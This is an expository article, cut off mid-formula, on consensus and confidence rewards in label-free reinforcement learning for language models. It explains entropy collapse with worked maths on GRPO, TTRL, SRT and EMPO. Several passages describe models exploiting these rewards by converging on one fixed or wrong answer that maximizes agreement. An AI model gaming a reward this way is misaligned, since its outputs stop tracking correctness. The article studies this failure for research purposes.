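# Entropy collapse and degenerate answers when language models are rewarded for agreeing with themselves

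## What is a consensus reward, and how is diversity measured?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so it may give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Reinforcement learning, a common way of making models better at mathematics and similar tasks, uses this variation. The model writes a batch of attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually comes from a comparison with a known correct answer, which makes it a ground-truth reward. A consensus reward instead scores each attempt by how much its final answer agrees with those of the other attempts at the same problem, so it doesn't require a known answer.

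Several research groups have found that this training makes models answer more questions correctly, at least for a while. It also narrows the range of answers a model gives, whether or not they are right. After long training, the model can end up giving one fixed answer to each question, or even the same answer to every question. Both effects start from the simple way the reward is calculated.

### One problem, eight rollouts

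Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a teacher has left after buying 7 boxes of 12 and giving 15 pencils away. The right answer is 69. The model writes eight rollouts, each a complete response with reasoning and a final answer. Five end in 69. Two end in 99 because they add the 15 pencils instead of subtracting them. One ends in 59 because it works out 7 × 12 as 74.

The most common consensus reward is the majority reward, which treats the most frequent answer as correct although nobody has checked it. That answer, here 69, is called the pseudo-label. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a rollout gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise, so the eight rewards here are five 1s and three 0s. EMPO, a softer version, gives each rollout a reward equal to the share of the group that agrees with it, which here would be 5/8 for each 69, 2/8 for each 99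 and 1/8 for the 59.

The training algorithm then turns rewards into advantages, numbers that set how strongly and in which direction the update shifts the probability of each rollout. Most of the work on consensus rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For rollout *i* in a group with rewards *r*, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

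and every token of the rollout receives the same value. In the pencil problem the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the five majority rollouts get about +0.77 each and the three others about −1.29. The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root would give +0.72 and −1.21.

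Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so when only a few rollouts disagree with the majority, each of them gets a large negative advantage. If seven rollouts agree and one differs, the seven get +0.38 each and the other gets −2.65. If all eight agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards vary little. Some variants of GRPO drop the division for that reason, which would give advantages of +0.375 and −0.625 in the pencil problem.

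This arithmetic doesn't depend on 69 being correct. If five rollouts had added the 15 pencils and three had subtracted them, the answers of 99 would have received +0.77 and the correct answers −1.29.

### Two training loops

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. Zuo and colleagues train a model on the very questions of a benchmark, without their answers, and then grade it on them. The loop runs like this:

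1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the 64 responses for training and gives each a reward of 1 or 0.
4. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages and updates the model.
5. The updated model writes the next set of responses, and a new vote supplies a new pseudo-label.

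This training ran for 80 episodes on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The same model gained 36.7 points on the MATH-500 benchmark but lost 1.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), which uses the same reward, mostly on larger training sets, with separate problems for testing. Each iteration samples 32 rollouts for each of 16 prompts and uses all 32 for both the vote and the update. Rollouts without a readable final answer don't vote, and if none of the 32 has a readable answer, the program drops the prompt. Instead of GRPO, Shafayat and colleagues use RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the *other* rollouts from each reward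 and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the pencil problem, rollouts that match the majority answer would get +0.43 and the rest −0.71. With training problems from the MATH dataset and past AIME contests, SRT reached about the same peak accuracy on held-out problems as training with the correct answers, though longer runs could collapse.

Researchers use consensus rewards because correct answers are expensive and sometimes do not exist. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervision bottleneck in RLVR, which is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, ones that a program can check. People have to produce the answers, and once models match or pass the experts in a field, reliable answers become hard to get at any price. Shafayat and colleagues consider problems that no human can solve. Unlabelled questions are plentiful,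 and the vote adds almost no computation because reinforcement learning typically samples 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt anyway. The method needs final answers that a program can extract and compare, so it fits mathematics much better than essays.

A model can learn from unchecked answers even on problems it mostly gets wrong. Part of the reason, according to *TTRL*, is that a wrong pseudo-label can still produce many correct rewards. A wrong rollout that differs from a wrong pseudo-label gets 0, which is the correct reward for it. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially picked the correct answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the responses.

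That protection lasts only while the wrong answers stay scattered. If eight rollouts are all wrong and only two of them agree, the other six correctly get no reward, but if all eight give the same wrong answer, all eight are wrongly rewarded.

### Where the idea comes from

Voting was at first a way to choose among a model's answers, without any training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions per problem and returned the most frequent answer. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5% when it always took the most likely next token and 74.4% with the vote. They hypothesized that a hard problem has several routes to its one correct answer, while faulty reasoning is less likely to reach the same wrong answer twice. The vote therefore depends on variety, because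 40 copies of one solution carry no more information than a single copy.

In 2022, Huang and colleagues moved from voting to training by fine-tuning a model on those of its own solutions that agreed with the majority. The labels came from the starting model's vote and stayed fixed, so the accuracy of that vote should limit how accurate the trained model can become. TTRL and SRT instead take a fresh vote from the current model at every iteration, and Zuo and colleagues found that this lets the model exceed that limit. After training, a single response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was on average more accurate than a majority vote over 64 responses from the original model, on every benchmark in their comparison.

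Treating a model's confident guesses as labels is much older than language models. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, considered a classifier with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and proposed to maximise

$$C(\theta) = L(\theta) - \lambda H(\theta)$$

Here *L* is the log-likelihood of the known labels, *H* is the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the unlabelled examples, and λ sets the weight given to *H*. Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. It is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when the classes are equally likely. The objective therefore favours classifiers that make confident predictions on the unlabelled examples. Self-training, in which a classifier labels the examples it is confident about and learns from them, is the case λ = 1. He and colleagues trace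 today's label-free rewards for confidence back to this work and to the pseudo-labelling that Lee proposed for classifiers in 2013.

Grandvalet and Bengio cautioned that unlabelled examples are informative mainly when the classes overlap little. Across 75 set-ups with two artificial classes, their method had an average error of 14.1%, against 14.9% for the same classifier without the unlabelled examples and 10.4% with every label known. They also built a case in which the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, so the clusters gave no information about the classes. There, cross-validation on the labelled examples set λ close to zero, and the unlabelled data did no harm. A consensus reward lacks this safeguard because, without labelled examples, there is no *L* to counteract the pressure towards certainty and no held-out accuracy with which to choose λ.

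### Measuring spread and success

Answer entropy is the entropy of the distribution of final answers to one prompt *x*:

$$H(A \mid x) = -\sum_a p(a \mid x)\,\log p(a \mid x)$$

The pencil problem's shares of 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8 give an entropy of 0.90 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Eight different answers would give 2.08, and eight identical ones would give 0. Because entropy is computed for one prompt at a time, it is zero both for a model that always answers each question correctly and for one that answers "1" to everything. Detecting the second case, constant-answer collapse, requires comparing answers across prompts.

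Token entropy applies the same formula to the model's next-token distribution at each step and averages over the steps of a response. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathcal{H} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathcal{H}_t\right]$$

where |*y*| is the length of the response in tokens and the outer average runs over prompts and responses. A step at which the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50 nats. If the other nine tokens of a ten-token response are certain, the token entropy of the response is 0.05.

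*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses "entropy collapse" to mean a substantial fall in token entropy during training that ends at a markedly low level, with probability concentrated on a limited set of tokens. The term can also describe a fall in answer entropy, as long as the writer specifies which entropy is meant.

The other measures concern correctness. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single response. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing *n* samples, at least *k* of them, and counting the *c* correct ones:

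$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* samples picked from the *n* are all wrong. The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k* is too low on average. Maj@k is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among *k* samples. These measures can differ sharply, as they do on a second, harder problem where one of eight rollouts is right, six share a wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer.

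| Measure | Pencil problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy (nats) | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Pass@1 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Pass@4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pass@8 | 1 | 1 |
| Maj@8 | 1 | 0 |

If the model always gave the majority answer to both problems, its average pass@1 would rise from 0.375 to 0.5, but its average pass@8 would fall from 1 to 0.5 because it could no longer solve one of the problems. A model's coverage is the set of problems it can solve within a given number of samples, and pass@k at large *k* measures it.

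Coverage can be much higher than single-attempt accuracy. Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. They also varied the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random as it rises. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a more varied set of samples is more likely to include a correct one.

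### The same answer in different words

In the pencil problem, the eight rollouts could all end in 69 instead, but reach it in different ways. One multiplies 7 by 12 and subtracts 15. Another first splits the product into 70 and 14. A third takes the 15 from the first five boxes, which leaves 45, and then adds the 24 pencils in the other two. The answer entropy is then zero and every rollout gets a majority reward of 1, but the token entropy is above zero because the texts differ.

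*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 nats. Counting the two Paris answers as one lowers it to 0.33 nats.

A final answer is a function of the text that contains it, so answer entropy can never exceed the entropy of the whole response, which is the expected *sum* of the entropies at its steps. A model that always writes the same text therefore always gives the same answer, but the answer can also stay fixed while the text varies. Shafayat and colleagues saw collapsed models produce nearly random text before one fixed answer.

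Token entropy is averaged over steps, so it can be close to zero even when rollouts reach different answers. For example, a model might be certain of every token in a 100-token solution except one, where it gives "subtract" and "add" equal probability. The token entropy is then about 0.007 nats, but the answer entropy is 0.69 nats, because half of the rollouts end in 69 and half in 99.

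## Why does rewarding agreement lower entropy?

A consensus reward takes its pseudo-label from the model's own answers, so it usually favours the answer the model already gives most often, and each update makes that answer more frequent. Without using the correct answer, a short calculation for a single question shows which kind of entropy each reward minimises and how quickly the answers become less varied.

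### What each reward maximises

Suppose that a model gives three answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it writes very many rollouts, the vote always picks the first answer. The average majority reward is then the largest answer probability, 0.5. Training that raises the average reward therefore lowers the min-entropy,

$$H_\infty = -\log \max_a p(a)$$

which depends only on the most likely answer.

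Under EMPO's softer reward, a rollout with answer *a* receives that answer's vote share, *p*(*a*). The model gives that answer with probability *p*(*a*), so the average reward is the sum of the squared probabilities. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The sum is also the chance that two independent rollouts agree, and its negative logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order 2. If the reward were log *p*(*a*), the average would be the negative of the answers' Shannon entropy, so maximising the reward would minimise that entropy.

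All three entropies belong to one family:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_a p(a)^\alpha$$

Rényi entropy depends more on the common answers as its order α increases. Its limit is Shannon entropy as α approaches 1 and min-entropy as α grows without bound.

| Reward for answer *a* | Average reward | Entropy it minimises | Value for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if *a* is the most common answer | 0.50 | Min-entropy | 0.69 |
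| *p*(*a*), the vote share | 0.38 | Rényi, order 2 | 0.97 |
| log *p*(*a*) | −1.03 | Shannon | 1.03 |

Each of these entropies is zero if one answer has all the probability and positive otherwise. A model that always gives the same answer to the question therefore earns the highest possible reward under all three schemes, whether or not the answer is right.

The training algorithm treats each reward as a fixed number, although the reward depends on the model. This makes little difference here, because a small update doesn't change which answer is most common. For the vote share, the algorithm's gradient is half the gradient of the sum of squares, and for log *p*(*a*), the part it leaves out adds up to zero. Group size matters more, since with eight rollouts the vote picks the first answer in only about 68% of groups.

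Answer entropy can rise even when min-entropy falls. For example, if a model went from two equally likely answers to one with probability 0.55 and nine with probability 0.05 each, its min-entropy would fall from 0.69 to 0.60 nats, but its answer entropy would rise from 0.69 to 1.68 nats. To rule this out, we have to know which answers lose probability in an update.

### The covariance law

A result about entropy in reinforcement learning supplies the missing step. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the change in entropy from the covariance between how likely an action is and how much an update favours it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, restate the law for a tabular softmax policy. This is an idealised model with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each option. It exponentiates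 the logits and scales them to sum to one. If the options are the answers to one question and θ is a logit, then

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim p}\big(\log p(a),\ \Delta\theta_a\big)$$

Entropy falls if the update raises the logits of likely answers more than those of unlikely ones.

Since probabilities sum to one, small changes Δ*p*(*a*) alter the entropy by −Σ log *p*(*a*) Δ*p*(*a*). In a softmax, Δ*p*(*a*) is *p*(*a*) times the difference between Δθ for that answer and the average Δθ. Substituting the second expression into the first gives the covariance.

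Zhang and colleagues use the law to show that three confidence rewards, all computed from token probabilities, lower entropy. They leave majority voting to future work, so the derivation below uses their lemmas but is not a result they prove. It assumes many rollouts and a natural policy gradient, which changes each answer's logit by a step size η times that answer's advantage. The probability of the majority answer is *p*\*.

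1. The mean reward is *p*\*, so the majority answer has an advantage of 1 − *p*\* and every other answer has −*p*\*.
2. The covariance of log *p*(*a*) with these advantages is *p*\* log *p*\* + *p*\**H*.
3. The answer entropy therefore changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, p^*(H + \log p^*)$$

*H* is the average of −log *p*(*a*) over the model's answers, and −log *p*\* is the smallest value in that average. The bracket is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives all its answers equally often. Otherwise, the majority reward lowers the answer entropy. In the example, entropy falls at a rate of 0.5η × (1.03 − 0.69), or about 0.17η.

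By the same calculation, the vote-share reward lowers the entropy by 0.05η and the log *p*(*a*) reward lowers it by 0.13η. Most of the difference comes from the scale of the rewards. After GRPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, the three rates are 0.34η, 0.36η and 0.36η. No reward with the same standard deviation can lower entropy faster than log *p*(*a*), because the covariance is largest for a reward proportional to log *p*(*a*). In this example, a plain vote lowers entropy at 92% of that maximum rate.

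A ground-truth reward follows the same formula, with the probability of the correct answer in place of *p*\*, but the sign can change. If the correct answer has probability 0.2, the rate becomes 0.2 × (1.03 − 1.61) = −0.12, so rewarding it raises the entropy by 0.12η. The sign changes at a probability of *e*^(−*H*), which is 0.36 here. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the same threshold for single tokens. Raising a token's logit lowers the entropy of that step if the token's probability is above *e*^(−*H*) and raises it if below, and a penalty has the opposite effects. They use this to explain why entropy collapses in models that are repeatedly rewarded for likely, "safe" responses.

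Unlike the natural gradient, ordinary gradient ascent on the logits also multiplies each logit's change by the answer's probability. In the example, this slows the fall in entropy from 0.17η to 0.06η, but it can't turn the fall into a rise. Although pushing down other likely answers tends to raise entropy, it never outweighs the effect of pushing up the majority answer.

It is less certain how well the law describes real training. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance and the measured entropy changes matched exactly. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, by contrast, reports only weak rank correlations between the covariance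 and the entropy change. It suggests this is because the theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas practical training uses a different optimiser. Both quantities also fluctuated widely during those runs, which may have hidden a relationship that is clearer over longer intervals. All three papers test the law on token entropy, so they are stronger evidence for the general mechanism than for the exact rate at which answer entropy changes.

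Ground-truth training usually lowers entropy too, because the answers a model favours tend to be right more often. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. With a majority reward, the covariance is positive by construction. When He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each reward, its entropy fell faster with the majority reward than with the ground-truth reward.

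### From one update to many

He and colleagues also work out where repeated updates lead. Their objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from a reference policy. The policy that maximises this objective is a tilted version of the reference:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

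Here *y* is a complete response to the prompt *x*, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. With the majority reward, the exponential is *e*^(1/β) for every response that ends in the winning answer and 1 for every other response. The odds of the winning answer, *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*), therefore grow by a factor of *e*^(1/β). This is the natural-gradient update from the worked derivation, with a step size of 1/β.

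Their Theorem 1 covers a loop in which each iteration samples rollouts, takes a vote and updates the model, with the current model as the new reference. Renewing the reference is essential. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the majority answer in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.73 and stay there. The theorem has two assumptions:

- The same answer wins every vote, which is more plausible with many rollouts.
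- Each update raises the winning answer's probability.

Under these conditions, the probability of the winning answer converges to 1, and the remaining probability eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per iteration. That factor is *e*^(−1/β) only if every update reaches its optimum. The second assumption, as stated, is slightly too weak, since a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger version, in which every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum.

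With β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds in the example by *e*, or about 2.72. The last two columns of the table show the same updates with a ground-truth reward, assuming the answer with probability 0.2 is correct.

| Updates | Majority answer under the majority reward | Answer entropy (nats) | Correct answer under the ground-truth reward | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
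| 1 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Three majority updates reduce the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.02. Under the ground-truth reward, entropy rises slightly while the probability of the correct answer catches up with those of the other answers, then falls.

To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, using 1,024 rollouts per step so that chance would hardly affect the vote. The majority answer made up between 7% and 15% of responses at the first step and between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. It never changed on any of the four problems.

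These results confirm the predicted endpoint, but the odds of the majority answer don't grow by a constant factor. On one problem, they grew by about 8% per step between steps 10 and 15, and by about 60% per step over the next five. The theorem allows for this because its updates may vary in effectiveness, but the simple version with a fixed factor is only a rough guide to timing. The check is also small, and normal training uses far fewer rollouts, on many problems at once.

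In a second experiment, He and colleagues froze the rewards. They sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, voted once, and then made 1,024 updates with the same labels. The majority reward reached its maximum of 1, but accuracy on three mathematics competition benchmarks fell to zero. The experiment was deliberately extreme, because the updates soon made the model very different from the one that produced the rollouts. It still shows that a model can reach perfect agreement with its initial votes while losing its ability to solve other problems.

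The limit in Theorem 1 is less narrow than one might expect. All responses that end in the winning answer gain by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. Suppose the majority answer's initial 0.5 consists of two lines of reasoning, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. In the limit they have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves 0.67 nats of variety in the reasoning although the answer entropy is zero. In general,

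$$H(\text{response}) = H(\text{answer}) + H(\text{response}\mid\text{answer})$$

and the majority reward puts direct pressure only on the first term on the right.

In practice the second term may shrink too. The claim about proportions assumes exact tilting, and He and colleagues' model of partial updates tracks only the total probability of the winning answer. If each response had its own logit, ordinary gradient ascent would raise the logit of a likely response faster than that of an unlikely one with the same answer, so the more common line of reasoning would gradually displace the rarer one.

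### Sharpening as an explanation of the gains

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why accuracy can improve even if training only amplifies what a model already favours. It defines sharpening as any process that tilts a base model towards responses with a higher self-reward, meaning a score of the model's own certainty. Sampling at a low temperature roughly does this without training. One update with the reward log *p*(*a*) and β = 1 squares each answer's probability and rescales the results, as halving the temperature of the answer distribution would. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105.

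Sharpening helps when the responses a model is most certain of are also its best ones. Huang, Block and colleagues call this the sharpening mechanism. They suggest that models have "hidden knowledge", meaning that a model may assign good responses a high score yet rarely produce them, because finding the highest-scoring response takes too much computation. Training does some of that computation in advance. On this account, the method works by lowering entropy, so the fall in entropy can't be removed as if it were an unwanted side effect.

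Cui and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. In their experiments, performance *R* followed entropy *H* closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with constants *a* and *b* fitted to the runs. As entropy falls, performance rises towards a ceiling of *b* − *a*, which it reaches when the entropy is zero. They describe this as trading entropy for performance.

But the formula can't hold throughout training on a consensus reward, because it would make every loss of entropy an improvement. In long runs with the majority reward, He et al. found that agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. The account by Huang, Block et al. allows for both outcomes, because sharpening improves accuracy where the favoured answer is right and makes errors more consistent where it is wrong.

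### What GRPO does as agreement grows

Theorem 1 takes the reward as it is, but GRPO first converts rewards into advantages, which alters the pressure on a group that nearly agrees. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, a paper that proposes checking the winning answer with a proof program, work out the effect. If a share *v* of the group gives the majority answer, the mean reward is *v* and the standard deviation is √(*v*(1 − *v*)). The advantages are then

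$$\hat{A}_{\text{majority}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

When 32 of 64 rollouts agree, each of those 32 has an advantage of +1 and each of the others has −1. When 63 agree, the advantages are +0.13 and −7.94. As agreement grows, the update therefore rewards each majority rollout less and penalises each rollout that still differs more heavily. Chen, Fu and colleagues argue that this suppresses exploration. Clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a probability, doesn't help, since it leaves the sign of each advantage unchanged.

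In a group of *G* rollouts, the penalty can't exceed √(*G* − 1), because at least one rollout has to disagree for there to be a penalty, although it has been described as growing without bound as *v* approaches 1. The total penalty also shrinks as *v* rises, since fewer rollouts receive it. In a group of 64, the disagreeing rollouts' advantages add up to −32 at an even split and to −7.94 when only one is left. Without the division by the standard deviation, the total would shrink much faster, from −16 to −0.98. The division therefore keeps a substantial penalty on the last disagreeing rollouts for longer.

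When every answer in a group agrees, the reward stops changing the model. This can happen often well before the answer entropy reaches zero. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time, a group of eight is unanimous about 66% of the time. But the reward does nothing to restore the lost variety, and it penalizes a different answer unless that answer wins the vote.

Under a ground-truth reward, the same formula can make a rare correct answer more likely. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, whereas a majority reward would give it −2.65 if the other seven all gave the same wrong answer.

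Measurements roughly match this analysis. Chen, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with groups of eight and counted the different answers per problem during training. With the majority reward, the count soon fell until a single answer dominated.

### Which of two close answers wins

The assumption that the same answer wins every vote is doubtful when two answers start close together and the group is small. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the runner-up ends up winning. In their basic model, each answer has its own logit. The outcome then depends on the initial gap between the two leading logits, compared with the noise that sampling adds to the votes. For a small step size η, the runner-up wins with a probability of about

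$$P\!\left(Z > \frac{\text{initial gap}}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where *Z* is a standard normal variable and σ̄ measures the accumulated noise. In a simulated question with ten options and groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. The lead usually changed for the last time long before either answer came to dominate, because once one answer is clearly ahead, the reward widens its lead. On a difficult question, a few early groups of rollouts can therefore determine which answer the model settles on.

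Hwang and colleagues tested this idea on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark with three models. They counted a question as locked in when one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the sets of questions that they kept training afterwards, none of the 1,792 locked-in questions changed its answer. The basic formula predicted the winners poorly, because the answers share parameters in a real network, so pushing down a minor option also shifts the gap between the two leaders. A simulation that included this spillover, using measurements taken before training, predicted the winners better than a logistic regression fitted to the outcomes. When 64 questions trained together, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% for questions trained alone. A change of leader can correct an answer, since for one of the models the leader was wrong and the runner-up right on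 113 of the 500 questions. Long mathematical solutions may behave differently, because the experiments used single-letter answers and training without clipping or a KL penalty.

### Why one question affects another

The separate calculation for each question is also limited because a neural network uses the same parameters for all questions. Rewarding an answer to one question can therefore affect the model's answers to others, which doesn't happen in a tabular model.

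*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why reinforcement learning reduces the diversity of a model's output. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. The model's internal representations of different examples can be very similar, and when they are, an update that makes one response more likely tends to raise the model's confidence on other examples too. The argument applies to reinforcement learning in general, whatever the source of the rewards.

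*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives evidence that lost diversity spreads between questions. The study compared reinforcement learning for correct answers with repeated sampling from the untrained model, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base. The trained models gave fewer distinct answers on average, even on questions they had not solved. When a question has no correct rollouts, no answer to it is rewarded, so the narrowing there probably came from training on other questions. A majority reward would add direct pressure to narrow the answers to those questions, because it rewards the most common answer even when every answer is wrong.

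## How do consensus rewards compare with rewards for a model's own confidence?

A consensus reward measures agreement between rollouts, while a confidence reward is computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in a single rollout. Both make the model more likely to write what it already tends to write, and several papers treat them as versions of one method. They give similar results early in training. But a consensus reward based on majority vote directly rewards only the final answer, while a confidence reward acts on the whole text, so long training runs break down in different ways.

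### Four ways to measure confidence

Most confidence rewards date from May and June 2025. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which rewards a quantity called self-certainty. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced RENT, which rewards low token entropy. One version of EM-RL (Agarwal and colleagues) also rewards low token entropy, and another rewards the log-probability of the response. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLSC, which rewards the response's raw probability.

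In the formulas below, the response has *T* tokens, *y*ₜ is the token at step *t*, *p*ₜ is the model's distribution at that step, and *U* is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p_t)$ | Intuitor |
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | RENT, EM-RL |
| Mean log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | EM-RL |
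| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | RLSC |

Agarwal and colleagues used the sum of the log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues divided it by the length, which gives the mean in the table.

Self-certainty and token entropy take in the whole distribution at each step, including the tokens that the model didn't write. They compare the same two distributions in opposite order, because negative entropy equals KL(*p*ₜ ∥ *U*) minus a constant. The order affects which distributions count as confident, as an example with a vocabulary of four tokens shows:

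| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.27 |

The model is more confident in the top row by entropy but in the bottom row by self-certainty, even though in the bottom row it is undecided between two tokens. Entropy weights each token by its probability, whereas self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it depends largely on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. In a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, nearly all are unlikely at any given step. Prabhudesai and colleagues call Intuitor mode-seeking and RENT mode-covering, but those terms usually describe methods that minimise a divergence, and Intuitor and RENT both maximise one.

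Mean log-probability and sequence probability both use only the tokens that the model wrote, but adding predictable tokens can raise the first while lowering the second. Suppose a ten-token solution has a mean log-probability of −0.3, for a total of −3 and a probability of 0.050. Another solution begins with ten tokens that have the same mean, then repeats itself for 90 more tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.01. Its total is −3.9, its probability is 0.020, and its mean is −0.039. The padded solution therefore gets a higher reward than the short one under mean log-probability, but a lower reward under sequence probability.

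The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that likelihood, token entropy and semantic entropy measure different things and may rank responses differently.

### EMPO, between the two families

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) introduced EMPO, which clusters a group's rollouts by meaning and rewards each rollout with its cluster's share of the group. This reward is a vote share, but its stated purpose is to lower semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings instead of strings. Rewarding vote share strictly minimises Rényi entropy of order 2, so the paper is right to claim only that EMPO "approximately" minimises semantic entropy.

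Of the confidence rewards, RLSC's is the most similar to a consensus reward. Its average is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible responses, which is the chance that two rollouts match word for word. EMPO's average reward is the chance that two rollouts have the same meaning. If all the rollouts in the pencil problem reach 69 by different routes, EMPO's reward is at its maximum, while RLSC's is close to zero because no two texts match.

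The log-probability reward also has an answer-level counterpart, the log *p*(*a*) reward. Without the division by length, the average log-probability reward is the negative entropy of the whole response, so it directly penalizes variety in the reasoning as well as in the answers.

EMPO also drops questions whose semantic entropy is very low or so high that the answers are too scattered to be reliable. According to the paper, a model could still exploit the reward by settling on frequent but wrong clusters without reasoning carefully.

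### One formula for six rewards

He and colleagues fit all these rewards into a common formula:

$$r(x,y)=\psi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}H(q^i,\pi^i)\right),\qquad H(q,\pi)=-\sum_v q(v)\log \pi(v)$$

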